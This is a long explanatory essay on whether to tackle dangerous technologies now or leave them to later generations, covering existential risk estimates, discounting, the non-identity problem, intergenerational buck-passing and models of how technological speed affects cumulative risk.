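# Acting now or leaving it to later generations: time horizons in handling dangerous technology

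## Two time horizons and the choices between them

People who face a dangerous technology can try to solve the problem themselves, or they can try to survive, keep their options open and leave the solution to later generations, who may know more and have better tools. This choice comes up with nuclear weapons and nuclear waste, engineered pathogens, climate change and artificial intelligence.

Suppose a technology in worldwide use has, by the best estimates, a 1 in 500 chance each year of permanently ruining humanity. Engineers can install an expensive partial remedy today that halves the risk. A complete remedy may arrive in about fifty years, but nobody can guarantee it. A government could pay for the partial remedy, withdraw the technology, spend the money on research into the complete remedy instead, or change nothing and leave the matter to whoever holds office in fifty years.

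The danger here is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Permanence is a demanding condition, as two estimates quoted in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* illustrate. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at about 1 in 1,000. On those numbers, humanity would eventually recover from 49 in 50 such wars.

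An adviser who takes the long view would caution the government about rushing, because humanity is young. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* notes that our species is about 300,000 years old, that a typical species lasts roughly a million years, and that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more. Fifty years is very little on that scale, and by then people will probably understand the technology better than its builders did. A hurried solution may be bad and hard to undo. The adviser would therefore recommend staying alive, staying flexible and trusting our successors.

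An adviser who takes the protective view would answer that successors can solve the problem only if they exist and the problem is still solvable when they inherit it. They may be richer and wiser, or they may be distracted, divided or at war. Each year of waiting also carries another 1 in 500 risk. The adviser would therefore give more weight to a partial remedy available now than to a complete one that is only hoped for.

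### How far we care and how soon we act

The value horizon is how far ahead the interests that count in a decision extend. The action horizon is how soon the decision maker tries to have the problem solved. Knowing one tells you little about the other, so you can't assume that the patient adviser cares about the far future and the protective adviser about people alive today.

The astronomer Carl Sagan had a very long value horizon and a very short action horizon. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) argued that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could cool and darken the planet enough to make extinction possible. Assuming a steady population, lives of about a hundred years and another ten million years of human survival, Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people are yet to be born, which would make extinction about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of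 millions. He concluded that the superpowers should cut their arsenals "as rapidly as possible", to a small percentage of their size. He put the threshold for climatic catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads, and the two sides then had around 18,000 strategic warheads. Some researchers have since doubted that the climatic effects would be so severe. If they are right, extinction is less likely than Sagan feared, but the structure of his argument from a long future to quick action is unchanged.

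Sagan later gave this outlook a name in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), where he imagined species on planet after planet acquiring the power to destroy themselves. Each either sets limits and survives a "time of perils" or dies out. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view, writing in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, collects these passages and observes that Parfit's written work asserted the claim without arguing for it. The one argument MacAskill found is in a 2015 talk, where Parfit said that the danger will ease once people have spread beyond the Earth.

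Ord (2020) gives the most fully worked out version. In *The Precipice*, he argues that humanity's power to destroy itself has outgrown its wisdom, and he proposes a plan in three stages, which the essay *What is existential security* quotes at length. Humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, by getting out of immediate danger and building lasting safeguards. Next comes the Long Reflection, a period for working out what kind of future is worth having. Only then should humanity try to achieve that future. Ord thinks safety is urgent but nearly everything else can wait, so he would leave a great deal to later generations, provided they inherit a safe world.

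MacAskill starts from the same long value horizon and makes the case for patience. If civilisation may last for billions of years, altruists who wait a few centuries lose only a tiny part of the future they hope to influence. Meanwhile, a fund earning a real return of 5% a year becomes about 17,000 times larger over 200 years, and the people who inherit it will know more about science and ethics. MacAskill grants that unusually good opportunities today could outweigh these advantages, and whether today's are that good is disputed. He concludes that altruists should generally invest. 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* (2020) describes the resulting programme as research into priorities, building a lasting movement and saving money for later use. It also says that hardly anyone is purely patient or purely urgent, and that even the patient camp wants some money spent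 on present dangers.

A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose, while an impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choices. Someone who holds the person-affecting view can want protection at once, even leaving the far future aside. Shulman and Thornley estimate that a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost under $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Standard government figures for the value of a life make that reduction worth at least $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, which exceeds the cost without counting anyone not yet born. The result depends on the 0.1 figure, which is a judgement they illustrate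 but do not derive, though they think 0.5 is nearer the truth.

Nonzero's *The Case for Shorttermism* reaches a similar conclusion without the accounting. It argues that nuclear war or an engineered pathogen could come within a decade or two, so ordinary concern for oneself and one's children is enough reason to act. It adds that people are failing to look after even their short-term interests, and that talk of distant centuries may make a near danger sound remote.

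Counting only the living can also lead to haste. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now living will die anyway. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without the technology, but would have about 1,400 if it succeeded and held their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

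That threshold depends heavily on how far success would extend life. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and when waiting is an option, Bostrom often favours a modest delay. He says the paper covers only the person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for later. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, also thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his own chances of reaching 65, so an interest in one's own survival does not necessarily favour speed.

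Another way to combine the horizons, which few people defend in print, is to consider only the interests of people now alive. A decision maker who does this can leave alone a danger that will arrive after those people are dead, without any opinion about later generations' abilities. To an observer, this looks the same as patiently trusting later generations to handle the danger.

### The price of delay

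To anyone who does count future lives, delay seems at first to cause an enormous loss. Bostrom (2003) estimated that loss in *Astronomical Waste*. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might draw 10^42 computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. On these figures, the supercluster could support about 10^38 simulated human lives at a time. Each century's delay in settling it therefore forgoes about 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 every second. If only biological humans are counted, with 10^10 around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 potential lives per second.

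Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should accept a delay in technological progress of over ten million years in exchange for a single percentage point less existential risk. The more natural inference is that technology should advance as fast as possible, but any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future is at least a billion years long, one percentage point more chance of having it is worth at least ten million years.

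The huge numbers of future people cancel out of this comparison because they multiply the loss from delay and the gain from survival equally. The comparison depends only on the length of the delay as a fraction of the length of the future. Ord's later figure fits the same pattern. He estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of our potential out of reach each year. At that rate, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival offsets a delay of about fifty million years. The argument assumes that future lives count at close to full weight whenever they occur, which not everyone accepts.

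Bostrom's argument permits a long delay in developing a powerful technology if the delay makes it safer, but not a delay in dealing with an existing danger. In the invented case, it favours fitting the partial remedy now and allows as much time as needed for the complete one.

Bostrom said that the 2003 argument leads to a different conclusion on a person-affecting view. If nobody alive will see the benefits of an advanced civilisation, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each living person. That is a disaster on a scale similar to world poverty or disease, so reducing the risk becomes one important cause among several. If some living people might survive to enjoy those benefits, speed matters as well as safety. The 2026 paper examines that possibility.

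### Risk that builds up and risk that waits

Whether fifty years is a long time to wait depends on the danger during those years. The hazard rate measures this danger as the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 17% risk of global catastrophe over a century. If the rate is constant, it is about 1.85% per decade. Dividing 17% by ten gives 1.7%, which is too low because each decade's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened before it.

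Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. A total of X leaves a survival probability of e to the power minus X. At a constant 1% per century, the total reaches 1 after a hundred centuries, and the chance of surviving that long is about 37%. Ord compares this with a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth every century. Those risks add up to only 0.1 over all time, which leaves about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. *What is existential security* adds the correction that the risk need not keep falling if it starts low enough. At 1 in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be only about 1%.

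The weak point in Bostrom's ten-million-year figure is that it depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now and will become very low if humanity survives this period. If risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity's expected future would be 10,000 years, and a percentage point of survival would be worth roughly one century of delay. MacAskill makes the general point that if extinction risk stays high indefinitely, the case for placing enormous value on reducing it fails.

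State risk is risk that accumulates for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, which credits the distinction to Bostrom, gives asteroids as the example. MacAskill puts the annual risk of an asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million, which adds up to one in two million over fifty years and about 1% over a million years. The EA Forum entry associates state risks with nature, but nuclear arsenals also pose a state risk. Shulman and Thornley cite an aggregate of forecasts that puts the chance of war between the United States and Russia at 0.38% per year, or about 17% over fifty years.

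Transition risk, also called step risk, comes from taking a step such as launching a new technology. The usual example is advanced AI. Waiting does not by itself change this risk, so a launch with a 10% chance of ruin next year would still have a 10% chance in fifty years, unless somebody used the time to make it safer.

Real decisions often involve both. In the invented case, where the state risk is 0.2% a year, the complete remedy might itself be a hazardous technology, with a 10% chance of ruining everything if launched today and a 5% chance if launched in fifty years, after more research. Either way, success ends the old danger. Launching today gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting fifty years adds a cumulative risk of 0.1 before the launch, which lowers the overall chance to about 86%. But if the government fits the partial remedy and then waits, the cumulative risk is 0.05 and the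 overall chance is a little over 90%, so waiting becomes slightly safer than launching today.

### The responses available

That example uses two of the five main responses. Fixing the problem now, even in part, lowers the hazard rate from today onwards. Sagan's arsenal cuts and the Shulman and Thornley package both do this. Delay means postponing a risky step. It reduces transition risk if the time is used to make the step safer, but it doesn't reduce the risks that accumulate in the meantime.

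Restriction limits what people may do with a technology without eliminating it. The 1963 treaty that ended American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere left both arsenals in place. Restrictions can come quickly, often sooner than a solution that removes the danger, but somebody has to keep enforcing them.

A government or a donor can also set aside money, build knowledge or train people to carry on the work later. This patient programme succeeds only if the institutions that hold the money survive and their later managers still share the founders' aims. Lastly, one generation can leave the danger to the next, with or without the funds, records and skills to deal with it.

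Most actual policies combine these choices. The government in the invented case could fit the partial remedy, restrict the riskiest uses, fund research on the complete remedy and leave the final decision to its successors. But money spent on one of these measures is unavailable for the others. The government also has to check that the partial remedy does not produce lock-in, a situation that later people cannot change, or can change only with great difficulty. If fitting the partial remedy would rule out the complete one, the case for acting at once is much weaker.

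## Deciding whose interests count and what later people are owed

The government in the invented case has to decide whose losses to include when it works out what its partial remedy is worth. Today's citizens pay for the remedy, which protects both them and people born long after the last payment. The weight given to those later people affects how much the government should spend, and sometimes which policy counts as the cautious one.

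A measure that cuts the chance of extinction this decade by one percentage point saves, on average, 80 million of the about 8 billion people alive. Someone who holds the person-affecting view stops counting there or soon after, while someone who holds the impersonal view also counts 1% of all the future people whom extinction would prevent from living. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) gives 10^16 as a typical low estimate of the number of future lives. One percent of that is 10^14, or more than a million future lives for every present life saved.

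Now suppose the danger is two hundred years away. The value of the measure barely changes on the impersonal view, but it falls to roughly zero on the person-affecting view, because everyone alive today will probably be dead by then and almost everyone alive then would not have existed if we had chosen differently.

### Why few later people can say we harmed them

Most people find it natural to think that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody, now or later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls this the person-affecting intuition. Derek Parfit showed that it mostly doesn't protect later people, even though a ruined world seems worse for those who live in it. Philosophers call this difficulty the non-identity problem.

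Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called this the precariousness of existence. A large policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so different children are born. Those children have different children in turn, and after a century or two the population may contain nobody who would have existed under a different policy.

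Suppose the government leaves the technology alone, and an accident in 2200 makes the world permanently poorer. The people living then have hard lives that are still worth living. If the government had acted, they would never have been born, and other, better-off people would have lived in their place, so it is hard for them to claim that the government harmed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia applies the same reasoning to environmental policy, where the responsible choice very probably benefits no particular future person and only brings a different, happier set of people into existence.

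One could accept that the neglect wronged nobody, but Parfit thought it more reasonable to give up the intuition. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) proposed judging outcomes by how much they benefit people both in total and individually, and he counted being brought into a good life as a benefit. Other philosophers locate the wrong in the decision maker's reasons and attitudes. On their view, a government that knew about the danger and didn't care acted badly even if nobody ended up worse off than they would have been.

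There is also a middle position, on which possible people count for something but less than people who already exist. The economist Partha Dasgupta supports it with a case that Beard and Kaczmarek discuss in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. You can either save a dying person, who will then have fifty more happy years, or let that person die and create someone else who will have fifty equally happy years. Many people think there is more reason to save the existing person. They can think this and still give the possible person quite a lot of weight.

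The non-identity problem does not apply to harm to people already alive, including today's children, who may live into the next century. It also concerns only damage that leaves survivors. Extinction instead raises the question of whether it is bad that happy people never come to exist. A person could agree that we should leave behind a better-off population rather than a worse-off one and still be neutral about whether to leave one at all.

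Giving the future more weight can be a reason for less caution. In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach give the example of gene editing, which might one day produce people with greater abilities than ours. Someone who gives those people great weight may feel obliged to develop the technology and manage the risks along the way. Someone who mainly wants to protect the living may prefer strict limits on the research. But the example works only if delay would make the future much worse. On Bostrom's argument about delay, the future would be only slightly worse, and the living are the ones who can't wait, as in his 2026 calculation.

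### What a later loss counts for today

People who agree that later generations matter may still give a loss in a hundred years less weight than the same loss now. Economists usually do this with a rule that grew out of a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = pure time preference + curvature of utility × growth

Pure time preference is how much less someone cares about a benefit for each year it is delayed. Growth is the yearly rise in consumption per person. Curvature is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1.5, someone who becomes 1% richer benefits about 1.5% less from an extra dollar.

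With no pure time preference, a curvature of 1.5 and growth of 2%, the discount rate is 3%. A loss of $1 million in 100 years then counts as $1 million divided by 1.03^100, or about $52,000 today. The loss is discounted because later people will be richer, not because their interests count for less. After a century of 2% growth they will be about seven times as rich as we are, and an extra dollar would do them only about a nineteenth as much good as it does us. Adding a pure time preference of 1% raises the rate to 4% and reduces the loss to about $20,000.

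The growth term makes sense for a flood that costs rich people a small part of their income, but according to the abstract of *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate*, it suits only very small changes in individual wealth. If curvature is 1.5 at every level of income, the harm of losing 90% of one's income is almost five times what the rule implies, and the harm of losing 99% is about eighteen times. The error grows without limit as the loss approaches 100%.

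Extinction takes away future people as well as their money. If growth would have made their lives better, more is lost when those lives never happen, so the wealth they would have had is no reason to discount the loss. Extinction would also end the 2% growth, and even a disaster with survivors might turn growth negative. If people became 1% poorer every year for a century, the same rule would give a discount rate of −1.5%, and a $1 million loss at the end of that century would count as about $4.5 million today.

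Economists also disagree about the curvature. William Nordhaus treated it as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations and favoured a fairly high value, which reduces what we should sacrifice for richer successors. Nicholas Stern and Chris Taylor objected that, within one generation, a curvature of 3 would justify taking money from a rich person to help someone with a fifth of the resources, even if more than 99% of the money were lost along the way. Anyone who uses such a figure to limit what we do for later people should presumably support enormous transfers to the poor today.

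Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", though Beard and Kaczmarek note that he elsewhere described seeing time in perspective, with distant things looking small. Stern allows a rate of 0.1% a year, to reflect the chance that humanity will have died out before the benefits arrive. This rate should include only background risk. If the government also included the risk of the disaster that its remedy prevents, a greater danger would make the remedy seem less worthwhile.

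The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known argument for a higher rate. Suppose only one generation can make a certain investment, and each unit it gives up brings a small benefit to every later generation, forever. With no time preference, the endless benefits outweigh almost any sacrifice, so the investing generation should always give up more. Arrow thought this placed an unacceptable strain on it.

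Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that people alive now can get help only from one another, whereas later people can get help both from us and from their own contemporaries. They imagine miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that rescuers can pass through only from A to B. Rescuers in A should give priority to the miners in A, because B has rescuers of its own.

This is a good argument for leaving our successors some of the work on dangers they will be able to handle. But it depends on there being rescuers in B, and there are none if a catastrophe comes before our successors are born or makes the problem unsolvable before they inherit it. Beard and Kaczmarek also leave open what we should do if we become confident that later people could help but won't.

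They conclude that pure time preference only slightly weakens the case for preventing extinction. I think the effect is larger if the rate stays constant forever.

If population and quality of life stay as they are, the whole future, however long, adds up to no more than 100 years of today's wellbeing at a discount rate of 1% a year, or 1,000 years at Stern's 0.1%. Bostrom's argument for accepting ten million years of delay to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point fails at either rate.

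Even when future wellbeing is discounted at 1% a year, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is still worth a full year of everyone's present wellbeing, far more than governments now spend on preventing extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek's argument is stronger when they compare extinction with smaller changes. Extinction soon would wipe out the next few generations, whose wellbeing keeps much of its weight after discounting, while a slight improvement to life in 100,000 years loses almost all of its value.

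### Passing the bill on

A society may believe that later people matter and still fail to act on that belief. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner explains why with a deliberately simple model in which generations do not overlap and each cares only about what happens in its own time.

Front-loaded goods, such as cheap energy that leaves long-lived waste, benefit the generation that produces them and burden later ones. Back-loaded goods, such as research on a remedy that will take a century, do the reverse. A generation that cares only about its own time will produce too much of the cheap energy and too little of the research. Gardiner calls this buck-passing.

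The next generation faces the same temptation, so the behaviour repeats, and as the damage accumulates a catastrophe becomes more likely. The moral problem eventually gets worse too, because a generation in serious trouble may rightly claim self-defence when it imposes burdens on its successors that would otherwise be unacceptable. In the invented case, people who inherit a much higher yearly risk might rush out a crude fix with terrible long-term side effects, and it would be hard to blame them.

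Ordinary bargaining can't solve this, because later people can't reward or punish earlier ones. *Why we need future generations*, which defends a form of reciprocity with later people, explains that every generation except the first would gain if all cooperated. The first would contribute without having inherited anything, and each later generation can take what it inherits and then refuse to contribute.

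Real generations overlap, and most people care about their grandchildren. Gardiner accepts this and mostly blames institutions. People's concern for the future has little effect on markets or on governments that face elections every few years, so the results look as if nobody cared. If that is right, it also counts against deferral, because our successors may inherit the same institutions along with the danger. Gardiner proposes a global constitutional convention devoted to future generations.

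Gardiner's main evidence is climate policy. In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, he cites United Nations figures showing that global emissions rose 2.3% in 2024 to a new high. The UN's environment programme replies that projected emissions have fallen since the 2015 Paris Agreement. Gardiner answers that his theory predicts some action, enough to protect older people and give the appearance of progress. This makes the theory hard to test, since both inaction and modest action fit it.

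Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, who accept much of his analysis, object that failures of this kind are common in global diplomacy. If countries also fail to cooperate when the harm falls on people alive today, their failure on climate change is weaker evidence of a problem specifically between generations.

A generation can defer dealing with a danger without buck-passing. If it also leaves its successors enough money, knowledge and time to deal with the danger, they might have little to complain about. Gardiner objects to handing on burdens without compensation or consent.

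### Deciding for later people

A generation can also wrong its successors by deciding too much for them. Suppose the government in the invented case joins others in setting up a world authority that can ban any research it considers dangerous and that nobody can ever dissolve. People in 2300 may be safe under it, but they may also want to live differently and have no way to do so.

The moral claim is that later generations are entitled to decide some questions for themselves, such as how to govern themselves or which risks to run for their own benefit, because they will live with the answers. This claim to autonomy doesn't depend on later generations knowing more about ethics, which is a reason people often give for leaving such questions open. Similarly, adults are entitled to choose whom they marry even if their parents would choose better.

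Gardiner comes close to this point when he objects that later generations live under the "arbitrary and apparently unaccountable power" of earlier ones, which he connects with domination and political legitimacy. He is writing about buck-passing, but the power is just as unaccountable when a generation uses it kindly.

The non-identity problem weakens this claim less than it weakens claims about harm. People born under the world authority might never have existed without it, so it may not have made them worse off. They can still object that somebody else made a decision that was theirs to make, much as you could object if someone forged your signature on a contract that made you money.

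Nobody can have a right to inherit a world in which nothing has already been decided, since every generation receives languages, borders and cities that it had no part in choosing and would be much worse off without them. A more reasonable claim is that later people should be able to change what they inherit without intolerable hardship. Extinction would violate this claim more completely than any world government could, because it would leave nobody to decide anything. The claim therefore supports protecting our successors' lives, and opposes making the protective arrangements permanent when temporary ones would do.

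A sceptic could answer both complaints by pointing out that people who don't yet exist can't consent. That is true of every policy, including doing nothing, so a lack of consent can't be enough to make a policy wrong. But this doesn't make every policy acceptable. When doctors treat unconscious patients without their consent, we expect them to stop the bleeding but leave elective surgery until the patient wakes up.

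One possible substitute for consent is to ask whether we would accept the same risk ourselves, as an international principle on nuclear waste roughly does. Gardiner, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice*, shows that our own willingness is not enough. In the chapter's example, your office catches fire while a colleague is away, and the colleague phones to beg you to rescue a signed photograph with David Beckham. When you refuse, the colleague says that anyone in your place should go, because "I would be willing" to take the risk.

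That willingness is irrelevant, since the photograph isn't yours. Similarly, we accept risks for our own benefit, while our successors may get the risk and little of the benefit. Gardiner adds that they sometimes do benefit. If nuclear power reduces climate change, for example, later people might fairly bear part of its burdens.

It matters what later people receive in return for what we impose on them, and whether they can still refuse it. We can't ask for their consent now, but if they can reverse a policy, they can give or refuse consent later. They have no such choice about a danger that already exists when they are born, so compensation matters more when we pass one on.

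### How far concern for the living goes

Many near-term decisions don't depend on settling these questions. Shulman and Thornley use ordinary government accounting to reach their estimate of at least $646 billion in benefits. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. Cutting the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives on average.

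At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are already alive, and the value of their share alone exceeds the cost of the package.

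These are cautious assumptions. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. On the cautious figures, however, counting only living Americans, the package breaks even at a risk reduction of about 0.08 points, so a package half as effective as assumed would fail the test.

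The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost less than that.

They also argue that the impersonal view would require sacrifices that voters in a democracy would not tolerate for long. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay scientists to stay out of slightly dangerous fields, or to keep people in sealed underground colonies, trained to rebuild civilisation.

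Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument for prioritising the far future may require much less. It shows that, at today's level of spending, more money should go towards reducing technological risks. It doesn't show how quickly the good opportunities would run out, so it is consistent with stopping the increase at 2% of world output.

Shulman and Thornley expect the returns on additional safety measures to fall steeply, partly because the measures overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research could halve the first chance and an early-warning system could halve the second, so either measure alone would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point. Once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only a quarter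 of a point.

They infer that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the possible reduction in existential risk. That may be true, but someone who counts 10^16 future lives will still think the remaining quarter of a point is worth a lot of money.

Taking the long view also changes which projects are worth funding. A refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild would save few of the people now alive, so it does badly in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But it could keep the catastrophe from ending humanity. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund refuges up to the amount citizens are willing to contribute for moral reasons. An average of $5 a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year.

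There is some evidence that people could be persuaded. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. But respondents didn't have to pay anything, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would pay.

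Priorities among dangers also shift. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times more likely than an existential catastrophe caused by one, so preventing nuclear war looks better as a way to save present lives than as a way to protect the far future. Shulman and Thornley expect a government that gives weight to the far future to move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics.

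The difference is greatest for dangers far in the future. If the catastrophe the package prevents were a hundred years away, discounting at 7% would shrink the $1.27 trillion benefit to about $1.5 billion, and almost no Americans now alive would live to benefit. A government that wants to spend more than that has to care about later people for their own sake.

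## Working out how the danger changes with time

However much weight the government gives to later generations, it needs to know when the danger will be greatest and whether it will ever end. The answers affect how much the government can safely leave to its successors and whether faster technological progress makes people safer or less safe.

### Getting through faster

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level combines dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, with protective ones, such as making vaccines quickly. Progress takes the world through each level once, and the faster it moves, the less time it spends there. One can therefore add up the risk over technology levels instead of years. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the hazard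 rate at that level:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

Doubling the speed at every level halves the cumulative risk.

Suppose the world faces a 1% yearly hazard for 50 years and is safe after that. The cumulative hazard is 0.5, so the chance of survival is 61%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 78%. Now suppose that reaching safety also requires a single step with a 20% chance of ruin, however soon people take it. This multiplies both figures by 0.8, giving 49% and 62%. Faster progress still improves the chance of survival by shortening the dangerous period, but it doesn't reduce the risk from the step.

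Stopping progress for good at a dangerous level is the worst choice in this model. The hazard never falls, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 22,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but humanity would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If such shocks kept happening, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

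In this model, concern for long-term survival is not a reason to oppose acceleration, even though acceleration can look reckless to people living through it because it may bring a more dangerous period sooner. If the hazard is on course to fall fast enough for the cumulative risk to stay finite, acceleration reduces the total. If it isn't, humanity is doomed on its present course, so a temporary increase in speed can't make the final outcome worse, and a permanent increase may make survival possible.

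### When safety keeps its own timetable

This conclusion holds only if acceleration brings everything forward equally, including the protections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample. In it, the hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of dangerous technology and x shrinks as protective policies and tools improve. The protections depend only on calendar time, with x = (1 + t)^−2 at time t, while the dangerous technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k.

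With k = 0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−1.5, the cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is about 13.5%. If the dangerous technology speeds up to k = 1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−0.5. This rate still falls every year, but so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero. A falling yearly risk is therefore not enough to show that a world is becoming safe.

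The same thing can happen over a few decades. Suppose a technique for making deadly pathogens will arrive in 20 years, and a worldwide system that stops outbreaks will be ready in 50, with a hazard of 1% a year in between. The chance of getting through those 30 years is 74%. If faster research brings only the technique ten years sooner, the dangerous period grows to 40 years and the chance falls to 67%. If only the protective system is finished ten years sooner, the chance rises to 82%. Arguments for faster progress in general therefore don't justify speeding up one dangerous technology.

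*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) studies a danger with this structure. Clancy's time of perils is narrower than Sagan's. It begins when science lets small groups engineer extremely deadly viruses, and in the main model it ends only when something else, such as transformative AI, changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply. An extra year of science adds a year of danger, because it brings the start forward without moving the end, but it also makes later people richer and healthier.

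Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of science exposes each to an added risk of death, d. It also raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.26% through better health. The parent should accept the extra year if 2d is less than the total gain, which means d must be below about 0.19%. In Clancy's fuller models, the limit is 0.13% to 0.15%.

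To estimate the actual risk, Clancy uses a tournament in which superforecasters, who have good records on short-range questions, debated existential risks with subject experts. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a d of about 0.002%, and the experts' about 0.04%. Both are far below the limit, so on these forecasts the benefits of science far outweigh the harms, as long as engineered pandemics kill people without ending civilisation.

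The risk of extinction makes the value horizon matter again. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 4,375 during the time of perils. At that rate, pausing science for a year is better if the future beyond this period is worth more than about 95 to 470 years of the world's present wellbeing. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a risk of 1 in 625,000, which raises the threshold to between 19,000 and 91,000 years. The tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts, and Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk.

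Faster science might not add to the danger for two other reasons. The necessary discoveries may already be in print, in which case a pause would not prevent the danger. Or science may help to end the danger as well as start it. American research funding rose quickly in response to AIDS, and the number of COVID-19 trials was unusually large even for such a deadly disease. Clancy gives each possibility a 50% chance, and gives the experts a 25% chance of being right about the risk. That leaves about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5) that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

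A 6% chance raises the experts' thresholds about sixteenfold, to between 1,500 and 7,500 years of present wellbeing. Clancy acknowledges that this doesn't settle the question, since many people think the future is worth more than that. For them, faster science is still not worth the risk unless its chance of reducing extinction risk is large enough to compensate. Clancy is reluctant to take the model that far and recommends funding faster science and protection from its dangers as separate goals.

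### Danger that comes from taking steps

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks from developing technology, as opposed to having it. Suppose doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, there is twice the risk each year for half as many years, so the total stays the same. The economist Charles Jones compared this kind of development to Russian roulette, where playing faster doesn't change the danger of each round. If ζ is above 1, faster progress makes each step more dangerous and raises the total risk. If it is below 1, faster progress reduces the total.

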